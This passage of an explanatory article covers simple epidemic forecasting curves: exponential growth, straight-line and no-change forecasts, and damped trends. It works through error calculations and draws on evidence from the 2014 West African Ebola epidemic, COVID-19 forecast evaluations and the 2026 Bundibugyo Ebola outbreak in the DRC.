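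A forecaster can use these formulas to check whether a fitted growth rate is plausible for the disease. Confirmed cases in the DRC grew at 0.142 per day between 27 May and 6 June 2026. With a mean generation interval of 15 days, roughly Ebola's, that rate would require an R of about 4 to 8, depending on how much the intervals vary. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) gives estimates of about 1.5 to 2.5 for the early months of the 2014 epidemic. Much of the growth in confirmed cases therefore probably came from laboratories catching up with a backlog.

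### How long constant conditions last

Growth stays exponential only while R stays constant. Immunity lowers R slowly in a large population. If 5 per cent of people have had the disease, R falls from 2 to 1.9, and r in the simulated epidemics falls from 0.122 to 0.111 per day. In a city of a million people, that takes 50,000 cases. A forecaster can therefore ignore immunity after a few hundred cases in the city, but not in a boarding school.

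Ebola epidemics slow long before immunity matters. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to clustered contacts and to people changing their behaviour. In the models they cite, more than 70 per cent of infections could come from family or extended family, which agreed well with traced chains of infection. A patient can soon run out of relatives to infect even if nearly everyone else in the district is still susceptible. Earlier outbreaks in Congo (1976, 1995 and 2014) and Uganda (2000) levelled off within three or four generations, or about six to eight weeks.

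### How the error grows with the horizon

If the true growth rate is r and the forecaster uses r + δ, the forecast h weeks ahead is wrong by a factor of

e^((r + δ)h) / e^(rh) = e^(δh)

The invented series of five weekly counts gave r = 0.41 per week. If each count scatters by 20 per cent, the standard error of r is 0.2/√10, or 0.063 per week. An overestimate of that size makes the forecast 7 per cent too high after one week and more than double what it should be after twelve.

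The growth rate can also change after the last report. If the forecaster knows the current weekly rate exactly, but it then falls by s each week, a forecast h weeks ahead is too high by a factor of e^(sh²/2). The exponent grows with the square of the horizon. The table compares the two errors, with s = 0.03. At that pace, the growth rate would fall from 0.41 to 0.05 per week over twelve weeks, so the epidemic would still be growing.

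| Weeks after the last report | Overshoot if r is 0.063 too high | Overshoot if r is right but growth slows by 0.03 per week each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 times | 1.02 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 2.1 times | 8.7 times |

More precise counts reduce the first error but not the second. The first error is also somewhat larger in practice than in the table, which assumes that the forecaster knows the current level of cases. When a forecaster fits a line to the logarithms of the counts, an error in r tilts the line around the middle of the calibration window. With five weekly counts, the middle is two weeks before the last report, so three weeks ahead the error has grown for five weeks, and the forecast overshoots by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.2.

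Measuring the forecast horizon in doubling times gives a rule of thumb. If the estimated growth rate r is wrong by a fraction ε, the forecast m doubling times ahead is wrong by a factor of 2^(εm). Overestimating r by 25 per cent makes the forecast 1.4 times too high after two doubling times, 1.7 times after three and twice after four. Errors of 15 to 30 per cent are common with five noisy counts, so a sensible limit is two or three doubling times.

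If R = 2 and the generation interval is fixed, cases double once per generation, so limiting an exponential forecast to two or three doublings also limits it to two or three generations. That is six to nine days for an epidemic that doubles every three days and about six to nine weeks for one that doubles every 20 days. However, people and governments have more time to change the course of a slow epidemic before the forecast date.

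### When growth is slightly slower than exponential

Chowell and Viboud tested how badly an exponential performs when true growth is slightly slower than exponential. For each setting, they simulated 500 outbreaks from the generalized growth model, starting from one case, with r = 0.4 per day, 5-day generations and p between 0.9 and 0.96. With p = 0.96, they fitted an exponential to the first three generations and forecast the next three. The forecasts quickly rose above the simulated outbreaks. When they fitted the models to four or five generations instead, the exponential's estimate of r became more biased, while the generalized growth model's estimate became more precise.

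We can calculate the overshoot by leaving out the noise. With p = 0.96, the true growth rate falls from 0.40 to 0.32 per day over the first 15 days. A least-squares exponential with the first case held fixed has a rate of 0.355 per day. Its forecast of new cases is 1.4 times the true number one generation later, twice the true number after two generations and three times after three. With p = 0.9, the forecast is six times the true number after three generations.

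However, these outbreaks grow very fast. A rate of 0.4 per day with fixed five-day generations implies that each case infects about seven others, and the total grows more than 80-fold during the forecast, which is over six doublings. A forecast of one generation covers just over two doublings, which is within the rule of thumb, and overshoots by about a third.

The comparison also favours the generalized growth model because Chowell and Viboud used that model to generate the data. In a real outbreak, a forecaster has to estimate p from a short series that is usually noisier than their Poisson simulations, so the estimate may be too imprecise to help. Their result is a good reason to distrust a long exponential forecast, but it does not show that a forecaster with five counts should estimate p.

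### The initial growth rate and the current one

Ma and colleagues advise against using the exponential at all. In 1,000 simulated epidemics in a population of a million, the exponential's narrow confidence intervals for the growth rate r often missed the true value. The logistic and Richards estimates stayed close to the true value until the peak, as they did in Ma's simulated epidemic.

Before the peak, these curves can estimate the initial growth rate r well even though they estimate the final size K badly. The early counts already reflect r, while K depends mainly on later counts. A fitted K only has to bend the curve by about the right amount within the window, so it can be wrong by a factor of ten and still leave a good estimate of r.

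The simulations also suit the logistic curve. Ma and colleagues note that the exponential and the logistic are the first- and second-order approximations to growth in the standard susceptible-infectious-recovered model. In their simulations, growth slowed only because of immunity. Slowdowns caused by fear, changes in burial practices or travel bans need not follow a logistic curve.

More importantly, Ma and colleagues wanted the initial growth rate, from which epidemiologists calculate R0, but a forecaster needs the current growth rate. In the earlier example of a logistic epidemic with a ceiling of 10,000 cases, new cases grow at 0.70 per week at the start and at 0.40 by week eight. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of all eight weekly counts has a rate of 0.66, slightly below the initial rate and well above the current one, and its forecast for week nine is 46 per cent too high. Fitting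 only the last four counts lowers the rate to 0.60 and the error to 27 per cent. For week eleven, after the peak, both forecasts are more than three times the actual number of new cases.

### Which weeks to fit

The exponential needs a fitting window short enough that the growth rate hardly changes within it, but long enough to average out the noise. In his 2020 lecture notes, Ma concludes that no reliable method exists for choosing this window.

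We can see why by calculating both errors. When growth is slowing steadily, the slope of a line fitted to the log counts is the growth rate at the middle of the window, so the estimate is out of date by half the window's length. For the table, we assume that each weekly count scatters by 20 per cent and that the growth rate falls by 0.03 per week each week. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two errors.

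| Weekly counts in the window | Standard error of r | Error from the lag | Total error in the current r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.030 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.105 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.135 | 0.137 |

Five or six weeks is the best window here. If the growth rate falls by only 0.01 per week each week, the best window is eight weeks. Forecasters cannot estimate the slowdown well from so few counts, so they should fit several windows and show how much the forecast changes. If the last four weeks give a much lower growth rate than the last eight, either growth has slowed or the recent counts are incomplete, and either way the forecaster should shorten the horizon.

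Ma and colleagues found that combining daily counts into weekly totals barely changed their estimates. Weekly totals also remove the dips that occur when laboratories close at weekends.

### Fit new cases, with the errors in the right place

A forecaster should fit the exponential to new cases rather than running totals, because the errors in running totals are correlated. King and colleagues showed the effect on forecasts with 2014 data from Sierra Leone. They fitted a deterministic model to the running totals and a model with random variation in transmission to the weekly cases. The first gave a narrow forecast band, while the second gave a much wider one that expanded with the forecast horizon.

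This is partly because fits to running totals understate the noise. King and colleagues add that the first model left out the randomness of transmission, and they advise against forecasting with such models.

Official reports often come at irregular intervals. In 2014, WHO updated its Ebola totals every two to nine days, and *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* divided the new cases in each update by the number of days since the last one. If a total rises by 180 in nine days, the average is 20 new cases a day. The forecaster should still treat the 180 cases as one observation and compare them with the curve's total for those nine days. Entering 20 cases for each day would count one observation as nine and make the fit look far more certain than it is.

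The fit also depends on how much of the scatter is counting error and how much is chance in transmission. If all of it is chance in transmission, each week's cases vary around a multiple of the previous week's actual cases. Ma gives the likelihood for this case. With equally spaced counts and Poisson variation, the resulting estimate of the weekly multiplier is the sum of all the counts except the first, divided by the sum of all the counts except the last. For 20, 31, 45, 72 and 104, that is 252/168 = 1.5, so r = 0.405 per week. This is close to the 0.414 from the line through the logarithms, but here the forecast starts from the latest actual count, 104, so it is 156 new cases next week.

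Ignoring chance in transmission gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. In 400 simulated epidemics, Ma treated all the scatter as counting error, and the 95 per cent intervals for r contained the true value 43 per cent of the time for the logistic and 65 per cent for the Richards curve. Coverage improved when few cases were reported, because counting error then made up most of the scatter. With 2 per cent of cases reported and a window ending near the peak, Ma and colleagues found about 90 per cent coverage for the logistic and close to 95 per cent for the Richards curve.

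### Poisson and negative binomial noise

If the forecaster assumes Poisson noise, the width of the interval for the growth rate r depends only on the number of cases, not on how much the counts scatter. For the five invented counts, the 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.32 to 0.51 per week, a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.2 weeks. If the variance is six times the mean, it runs from 0.19 to 0.64 per week, a doubling time of 1.1 to 3.7 weeks. After twelve weeks, the uncertainty in r alone would make the forecast uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction in the first case and 15 in the second.

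Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, measured this overconfidence in estimates of R. Their model is closely related to the exponential, since it sets each day's expected cases to R times a weighted sum of recent cases. They simulated 1,000 epidemics in each of four settings. With R = 1.5, the 90 per cent Poisson intervals contained the true R 82 per cent of the time when the variance was 1.5 times the mean, but only 50 per cent when it was six times the mean.

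These results arise because the true standard error is √φ times the Poisson one when the variance is φ times the mean. When φ = 6, a Poisson interval is therefore only about 40 per cent as wide as it should be. More cases do not correct this, because they shrink the Poisson interval and the true uncertainty in the same proportion.

Němcová and colleagues compared two remedies. The quasi-Poisson method estimates φ from the residuals and multiplies the standard error by √φ, but it does not specify a full distribution of counts, so forecasters cannot use it to simulate future cases. They can use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance can grow either in proportion to the mean or with the mean squared. All these methods gave coverage close to 90 per cent, even when the assumed relation between variance and mean was wrong, though the intervals were slightly too narrow with only seven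 days of data. The negative binomial fits failed to converge in 18.7 per cent of runs, nearly all of which had little overdispersion. The researchers used the Poisson fit for those runs.

Correcting for overdispersion can change the conclusion as well as the width of the interval. For weekly Ebola cases in Guinea in 2014–15, the Poisson intervals for R rarely included 1, which suggested that the epidemic was clearly growing or shrinking, but the quasi-Poisson intervals often included 1.

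With five counts, the quasi-Poisson correction can also wrongly narrow the interval. The invented counts happen to lie very close to an exponential, so their residuals give an estimate of φ of 0.04, which would make the Poisson interval about five times narrower. A forecaster should not let φ fall below 1 without a very good reason, and should take a typical value from other outbreaks if the series is too short to estimate it.

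Overdispersion matters more than the choice of fitting method. Roosa, Luo and Chowell (2019), in *Comparative assessment of parameter estimation methods in the presence of overdispersion*, simulated noisy growth curves and fitted them by least squares and by Poisson likelihood. The likelihood fits were slightly more accurate, but the difference had no practical importance. Under both methods, uncertainty grew with overdispersion and shrank with more data.

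Even the correct noise distribution cannot make up for uncertainty about the curve. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) simulated epidemics that peaked on day 95 and fitted transmission models to the first 60 or 80 days. With negative binomial noise of known size, the 90 per cent intervals of forecasts from a single fitted curve contained only 50 to 60 per cent of the later daily counts. Ensemble forecasts, which did not rely on one curve, raised this to 87 to 88 per cent.

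Real forecasts have had the same problem. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Johansson 2024) evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95 per cent intervals contained the actual count less than half the time.

An exponential's forecast intervals can be too wide to be useful. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) compared models on US data. The exponential's 95 per cent intervals contained every later count but were 1.6 million wide on average. The Gompertz and Richards intervals were less than 50,000 wide but contained only 16 and 9 per cent of the counts, respectively. The exponential's typical error was slightly smaller than theirs, but a simple transmission model's was much smaller still.

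### West Africa, 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa is a well-known case of exponential forecasts extended too far. National case totals appeared to grow exponentially for the first five or six generations. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a scenario for Liberia and Sierra Leone with no added interventions or changes in behaviour. The scenario projected about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases.

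The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases across the region, according to Chowell and colleagues. The fair comparison is with the scenario's uncorrected projection of 550,000, which is 19 times the final total. The scenario ran about 17 weeks ahead, and an average error of 0.17 per week in the growth rate over that time is enough to produce a 19-fold gap. For comparison, an epidemic that doubles every 20 days grows at 0.24 per week.

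CDC's figure was conditional on nothing changing. Governments, aid agencies and the affected communities did change things, so the outcome does not directly refute it. Chowell and colleagues think the alarming early projections probably helped bring about the large international response. They also recommend treating any early projection more than a few weeks ahead as a scenario instead of a forecast.

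But the exponential would probably have been wrong even without a response. In most districts, cases had grown more slowly than exponentially from the start, but WHO did not release case data by district until November 2014. In Guéckédou, Guinea, where the epidemic probably began, growth had slowed by April, before any large-scale intervention. Chowell and Viboud report an average p of about 0.6 across districts, with values near 1 in Margibi, Bombali and Bo and near 0.1 in Bomi and Kenema.

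National totals can grow exponentially even if no district's cases do. Suppose each affected district reports a steady 20 cases a week, and the number of affected districts doubles every three weeks. National cases then double every three weeks too, but only until every district is affected. A forecaster who saw only the national totals could not tell that growth had this limit.

Shorter forecasts also ran high once growth slowed. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* updated its transmission model every week with new reports. By 28 September, its "no change" forecasts for Liberia had been too high for six weeks in a row. Even an "improved" scenario, which assumed reduced transmission, was too high. Weekly updating reduces the error from an outdated growth rate, but the estimate still lags when growth keeps slowing.

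Other forecasters allowed for the slowdown. *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak* used the IDEA model, which combines exponential growth with a decay parameter, d. The model gives [R0/(1 + d)^t]^t new cases in generation t. The logarithm of this is t ln R0 − t² ln(1 + d), which is quadratic in t. The decay parameter therefore has a similar drawback to the squared term in the polynomial examples, and a short series supports it only if the slowdown is strong.

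*Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted logistic curves to Liberia's running totals and correctly concluded, from data up to 23 October, that exponential growth there was over. This was about a month after CDC published its scenario. The paper also forecast that about 0.10 to 0.12 per cent of the population would eventually become cases. That is roughly 4,400 to 5,300 people in a country of about 4.4 million, or about half of the more than 10,000 cases Liberia eventually reported. The logistic model's earlier predictions had been more variable.

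Modellers of the 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic have mostly kept to shorter horizons. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), found in June that international teams had concentrated on the outbreak's current size and near-term course. CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* simulates chains of infection many times and stops each run when the outbreak dies out or reaches 5,000 deaths. CDC counts runs that reach the limit as very large, exponentially growing outbreaks and does not extrapolate them to a final total.

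## When is a straight line, or no change, the better choice?

An exponential forecast assumes that the number of people each patient infects stays the same. In many epidemics that number falls to about one and stays there for weeks, so new cases hold steady and the running total rises in a straight line. A forecast of no change in new cases is then correct. It also does well in many epidemics where new cases are changing, but it fails during the rapid growth typical of a new outbreak.

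### Three meanings of "linear growth"

Forecasters use "linear" for three different patterns. A straight line through cumulative cases means the number of new cases each week (the incidence) is constant. A straight line through new cases means incidence rises by the same number each week, so cumulative cases grow quadratically. A straight line through the logarithms of new cases means incidence rises by the same percentage each week, which is exponential growth.

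The three give very different forecasts for the invented series of 20, 31, 45, 72 and 104 weekly cases:

| What follows a straight line | New cases next week | New cases in four weeks | Running total after twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cases (latest week repeated) | 104 | 104 | 1,520 |
| New cases (rising by 21 a week) | 117 | 180 | about 3,060 |
| Logarithm of new cases (exponential) | 160 | 554 | about 45,000 |

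From here on, "a straight line" means a line through cumulative cases, which is the same as forecasting no change in the number of new cases per period.

Doubling times help distinguish linear from exponential growth. A running total that has risen in a straight line from zero takes as long to double as it took to reach its present size, whereas one that grows exponentially always doubles in the same amount of time.

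In real epidemics, incidence can stay constant, rise in a straight line, or grow faster. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, estimated the deceleration parameter p for 20 outbreaks. The average was 0.61, between linear incidence (0.5) and exponential growth (1), but most of the estimates were very uncertain. For AIDS in Japan from 1985 to 2012, p was about 0.5, so yearly new cases rose roughly in a straight line. Ebola in the Liberian district of Bomi had close to constant incidence.

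### Why new cases can hold steady

New cases stay constant only if R, the average number of people each case infects, is one. With a fixed generation interval, new cases change by a factor of R⁴ over four generations, which is 0.81 for R = 0.95, 1.22 for R = 1.05 and 2.07 for R = 1.2. A straight-line forecast, which assumes constant new cases, is therefore within about 20 per cent four generations ahead only if R stays within about 5 per cent of one.

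In standard models, where R falls only through immunity, R passes through one briefly at the peak. Yet *A network-based explanation of why most COVID-19 infection curves are linear* (Thurner, Klimek and Hanel, 2020) describes cumulative case counts that rose in nearly straight lines for weeks in countries as different as the United States, Sweden and Indonesia, where few people were immune. Something other than immunity must have held R near one, or made it appear so.

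One possible reason R stays near one is that people cut their contacts when risk rises and resume them when it falls. Bognanni, Hanley and colleagues (2026), in *Economics and Epidemics*, modelled this by having each person weigh the benefit of going out against the risk of infection multiplied by the harm it would cause. When infections are rare, nearly everyone goes out and cases grow exponentially. As infections rise, people stay at home until R reaches one, and new infections then remain roughly constant, which the paper calls the "slow burn".

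The model also gives the level at which new infections settle. If each case would infect 2.5 others under normal behaviour, susceptible people must cut their activity to 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, of normal for infections to hold steady. The greater the harm from infection, the fewer infections it takes to make people cut back this much, and doubling the harm halves the plateau.

The plateau occurs only if infection has serious consequences and few people are immune. The model also assumes that people know the current risk and respond to it at once. Bognanni and colleagues fitted an extended version to daily data from 921 US counties between February and July 2020, and it closely matched cases, deaths and economic activity. They project that without a vaccine or restrictions, the epidemic would continue slowly for three to four years, with about 300,000 US deaths a year at first. Vaccines arrived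 within months, so nobody can check that projection.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, reached a similar plateau by making transmission fall as daily deaths rise. In one scenario, each case would normally infect three others in a population of 10 million, and 50 deaths a day halve transmission. Deaths then settle at about 71 a day, the level that cuts transmission to a third. But deaths follow infections by weeks, so people respond late, and longer delays make the epidemic oscillate more around the plateau.

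Data on people's movements contradict the simplest version of this explanation. The model predicts that people start moving around more only after deaths peak, but in most of the 17 US states that Weitz and colleagues examined, they did so before the peak. The researchers could reproduce this pattern by adding fatigue with distancing and lasting precautions, such as masks, that made each contact safer. With those additions, behaviour can produce a plateau, a second rise or a steady decline, so a forecaster cannot assume that a plateau will last.

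Thurner and colleagues proposed a different explanation for linear growth, in which contact networks are so sparse that patients soon run out of new people to infect, as in Ebola's family clusters. They varied the average number of contacts per person in simulations and found a critical number below which the running total of cases rose in a nearly straight line and above which it followed the usual S-shaped curve. For COVID-19, they put the critical number at 7.2 contacts and the actual number at about 5, so they expected linear growth.

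*Infection curves on small-world networks* (Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi, 2021) repeated the simulations and found straight lines only very close to the critical number. Below it, R was less than one and outbreaks died out. The original test classed growth as linear when the standard deviation of daily new cases was low, but it is also low when an outbreak is dying out with very few cases.

In *Reply to Kuśmierz and Toyoizumi* (2021), Thurner and colleagues said they had claimed linear growth only for R near one. That is hard to reconcile with their settings for the United States, where 5 contacts is about 30 per cent below the critical number. Sparse contacts can explain why an epidemic slows early, but not why R would stay at one.

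### When testing capacity draws the line

Limited testing can also make the total number of confirmed cases rise in a straight line. If laboratories can confirm only 100 cases a week, the total rises by 100 a week however fast the disease spreads. Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla (2020), in *On the dynamics of the Coronavirus epidemic and the unreported cases*, point out that an epidemic is very unlikely to level off by itself just as it reaches the testing limit. They also show that undetected cases then grow exponentially, because people who do not know they are infected do not isolate.

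Suppose laboratories confirm at most 100 cases per generation, each confirmed patient infects one other person and each unconfirmed patient infects 1.5. If the first generation has 120 cases, the next five have 130, 145, 168, 201 and 252, but only 100 are reported each time. Growth speeds up from 8 to 25 per cent per generation because a rising share of patients is unconfirmed. *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* (2020) describes the same acceleration when an outbreak exceeds the capacity for testing and contact tracing.

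Thurner and colleagues rejected limited testing as the explanation for the straight line in most of Europe, where tests were plentiful by May 2020. In an outbreak with few laboratories, a forecaster should check for this problem before trusting a straight line. The share of tests that come back positive usually rises when testing reaches its limit. Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla recommend substantially increasing testing whenever cases level off. If confirmed cases then jump, limited testing probably caused the plateau.

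### Why a no-change forecast is hard to beat

A no-change forecast can be accurate even when R is not one, because recent growth is often a poor guide to future growth. Suppose an epidemic rises and falls in waves, so that its growth rate varies around zero with variance s². Let ρ be the correlation between the growth rate in recent weeks and the average growth rate over the forecast horizon. If we ignore noise in the counts, the expected squared errors in the growth rate are:

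- s² for no change
- 2(1 − ρ)s² for an exponential that continues the recent growth rate
- (1 − ρ²)s² for a forecast that first multiplies the recent growth rate by ρ

An exponential forecast is more accurate than a no-change forecast only if ρ, the correlation between the recent growth rate and the next one, is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.3, the exponential's squared error is 40 per cent larger than that of no change. If ρ is 0.6, it is 20 per cent smaller. In both cases, shrinking the recent growth rate towards zero gives a smaller error than either forecast.

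Noise in the counts also favours a no-change forecast when growth is slow. Suppose cases grow at a constant rate and the forecaster has five weekly counts, each with a random error of 20 per cent. If cases take more than about eight weeks to double, repeating the latest count as the forecast for four weeks ahead gives a smaller expected squared error on the log scale than fitting an exponential.

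A new outbreak is different because people usually notice it when cases are growing. Its growth rates vary around a positive average, m, which adds m² to the squared error of the no-change forecast. If m is as large as s, the exponential forecast has the smaller squared error whenever ρ is positive. In the invented series, where cases grow at 0.41 per week, a no-change forecast would be about five times too low after four weeks.

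### How no change did against real forecasts

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of US teams, used a no-change baseline that repeated the latest week's count as its central forecast and based its range of uncertainty on past weekly changes. Evaluators compared the forecasts by the weighted interval score, which extends average error size to forecasts that give ranges. Lower scores are better, and a relative score of 1 means a forecast did as well as the baseline.

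Most models forecast COVID-19 deaths better than a no-change forecast did. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. Of the 28 models, 18 had a relative score below 1, meaning they did better than no change. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, scored best at 0.61.

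| Horizon | Score of no change | Best model's score | Models with a better score than no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 35.8 | 24.9 | 11 |
| 4 weeks | 70.1 | 39.9 | 19 |

The no-change forecast's error score was almost twice as high four weeks ahead as one week ahead, because a flat forecast falls further behind the longer a trend continues. Its worst errors tended to follow weeks when a state reported a backlog of old deaths, because the forecast repeated the inflated count. Early outbreak reports often contain such backlogs, so averaging the last two or three weeks is safer than copying the latest one.

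A no-change forecast was much harder to beat for cases than for deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated US case forecasts made between July 2020 and December 2021 for one to four weeks ahead. Of 22 models, 7 beat the no-change baseline for states and 11 beat it for the whole country. Forecasters could use recent cases to predict deaths, because cases rise first, but they had no equally clear early signal for cases.

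The flat forecast did well near peaks and poorly when cases were rising or falling quickly. It still beat most teams in those phases, but only because its forecast ranges were wider. The teams tended to forecast too few cases during growth and too many during decline, and they were too confident in both.

*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports similar results for October 2020 to April 2021. Over the whole period, the ensemble forecast was no better than a forecast of no change for cases three and four weeks ahead, but it was clearly better for deaths. Most models performed poorly in the autumn, when governments were rapidly changing restrictions.

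Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, compared a forecast of no change with a straight line that extended the previous two weeks' trend in reported cases. Four weeks ahead, the no-change forecast was off by 48 per cent on average and the trend line by 54 per cent. The gap was smaller within the later waves, with errors of 74 against 77 per cent in spring and summer 2021 and 47 against 48 per cent in the Delta and Omicron wave. About two-thirds of the submitted models did worse than the no-change forecast.

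The comparison used average percentage error, which favours low forecasts. If 100 cases become 400, a forecast of 100 has an error of 75 per cent. If cases stay at 100, a forecast of 400 has an error of 300 per cent. On the log scale, the two errors are the same size. The small advantage of the no-change forecast over the trend line may therefore come from the choice of error measure.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared bets on the running total of US measles cases with an automatic time-series method. The method was fitted only to past totals and chose from a family of models that includes a straight line. It beat the market every month from January to April 2026, even though bettors could also use news and expert models. Its average log score, which rewards giving high probability to what happened,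 was about 34 per cent better. The test covered only four months of one disease and did not include a no-change forecast.

All these evaluations cover diseases with long records and many reporting areas. None tests forecasts made from five counts in a new outbreak, where sustained growth is more likely and a no-change forecast is therefore weaker.

### The damped trend

A forecaster who expects growth to continue, but not at its present pace, can use a damped trend. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the method in 1985. The growth rate shrinks by a fixed fraction each week, so if φ is the share that remains, the forecast h weeks ahead is

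new cases = latest count × exp[r(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)]

φ = 1 gives an exponential, and φ = 0 gives no change. For values in between, the sum approaches φ/(1 − φ), so new cases level off and the running total eventually rises in a straight line. The table starts from the latest count of 104, with r = 0.41 per week.

| Forecast | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 12 weeks ahead | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
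| No change (φ = 0) | 104 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 144 | 274 | 479 | 536 |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 150 | 370 | 1,469 | about 4,200 |
| Exponential (φ = 1) | 157 | 536 | about 14,250 | no limit |

The one-week forecasts that include growth are within 9 per cent of one another. At twelve weeks, raising φ from 0.8 to 0.9 triples the forecast. Five counts cannot determine φ, for the same reason that they cannot measure a slowdown, so the forecaster has to take φ from past outbreaks or show results for several values. Forecasting software commonly keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98.

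Damping resembles the decaying growth rate of the Gompertz curve. However, new cases in a Gompertz curve peak and fall to zero, while in a damped trend they only stop rising, so a damped trend cannot forecast a peak or a final size.

Damped trends have a good record on other kinds of data. In the 2018 M4 competition, which tested methods on 100,000 series, a damped trend had an average percentage error of about 12.7. An undamped trend had an error of about 13.8, slightly worse than the 13.6 of a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. The damped trend also beat the undamped one in the earlier M3 competition, on 3,003 series.

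Most of those series came from business, economics and demography, and the methods extended straight lines rather than exponentials. Epidemics can grow much faster, and their growth rates can reverse within weeks. The competitions are good evidence that trends usually weaken, but they do not provide a value of φ for an outbreak.

### What a wrong forecast costs

The better choice also depends on how people will use the forecast. If an epidemic doubles every 1.7 weeks, weekly new cases grow about 3.4-fold during a three-week delay in responding. Planners can often move beds and staff elsewhere if a district turns out not to need them. This is a reason to plan for continued growth when a response is slow to organise and easy to reverse.

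A forecast that is many times too high can also do damage by justifying harmful restrictions or drawing staff away from other diseases, and people may ignore the next warning. It is hard to measure how much one false alarm reduces trust. The CDC's 2014 Ebola scenario far exceeded the actual number of cases, but it probably helped bring about the international response.

Underprediction can also damage confidence in forecasts. The CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021 after reported counts repeatedly fell outside the forecast ranges during surges.

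If a planner can roughly estimate the loss from each bed short, a, and from each bed too many, b, a standard rule from stock planning gives the number to prepare. The planner should prepare enough beds that the probability of demand not exceeding them is a/(a + b). Suppose the central forecast is that 274 patients will need beds in four weeks, and the uncertainty on the log scale is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each bed short is nine times as bad as each bed too many, the planner should prepare about 520 beds. If each bed too many is three times as bad as each bed short, the figure is about 196.

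The planner gets both answers from one forecast, without switching to an exponential curve to be cautious or a straight line to be reassuring. This requires a range that reflects the real uncertainty, and ranges from a single curve are usually too narrow.

Because forecast errors differ in their consequences, the forecast with the best average score may not lead to the best decision. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) therefore scores forecasts by the resource allocation decisions they lead to. A no-change forecast may score well over two years of mostly slow change but still leave a hospital short of beds in the few weeks when cases surge.

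## How did the simple curves do in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic?

The Ebola epidemic in the DRC is a real test of these curves because the counts needed to judge them came after the early reports. In mid-May 2026, there was little sign of how large it would become. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks* reports that the two earlier outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus ended with 131 cases in Uganda in 2007 and 62 in the DRC in 2012. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) dates the first known patient's symptoms to 24 April and the first positive laboratory result to 14 May, 20 days later. By 2 December, WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, and transmission was still high.

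### Forecasts from the first five totals

Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, collected the confirmed totals from the DRC's daily situation reports up to 14 July. The table gives 13 of those totals and the average number of new cases per day since the previous row.

| Report | Date | Confirmed cases | New cases a day |
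|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 May | 8 | – |
| 5 | 19 May | 51 | 9 |
| 10 | 24 May | 105 | 11 |
| 15 | 29 May | 263 | 32 |
| 20 | 3 June | 381 | 24 |
| 25 | 8 June | 598 | 43 |
| 30 | 13 June | 782 | 37 |
| 35 | 18 June | 933 | 30 |
| 40 | 23 June | 1,118 | 37 |
| 44 | 27 June | 1,274 | 39 |
| 50 | 3 July | 1,528 | 42 |
| 55 | 8 July | 1,792 | 53 |
| 61 | 14 July | 2,073 | 47 |

Suppose a forecaster on 3 June had only the first five rows and wanted to predict the total at report 40. The next table compares three simple forecasts, calculated afterwards from the published counts, with the reported totals. One is an exponential fitted to the logarithms of all five totals. Another is an exponential that starts from the latest total, 381, and keeps the growth rate of the latest interval. The third is a straight line that adds 23.6 cases a day, the average over the latest interval.

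| Forecast from report 20 | Report 25 | Report 30 | Report 35 | Report 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, all five totals | 1,460 | 3,830 | 10,100 | 26,300 |
| Exponential, latest interval | 552 | 800 | 1,160 | 1,680 |
| Straight line | 499 | 617 | 735 | 853 |
| Reported | 598 | 782 | 933 | 1,118 |

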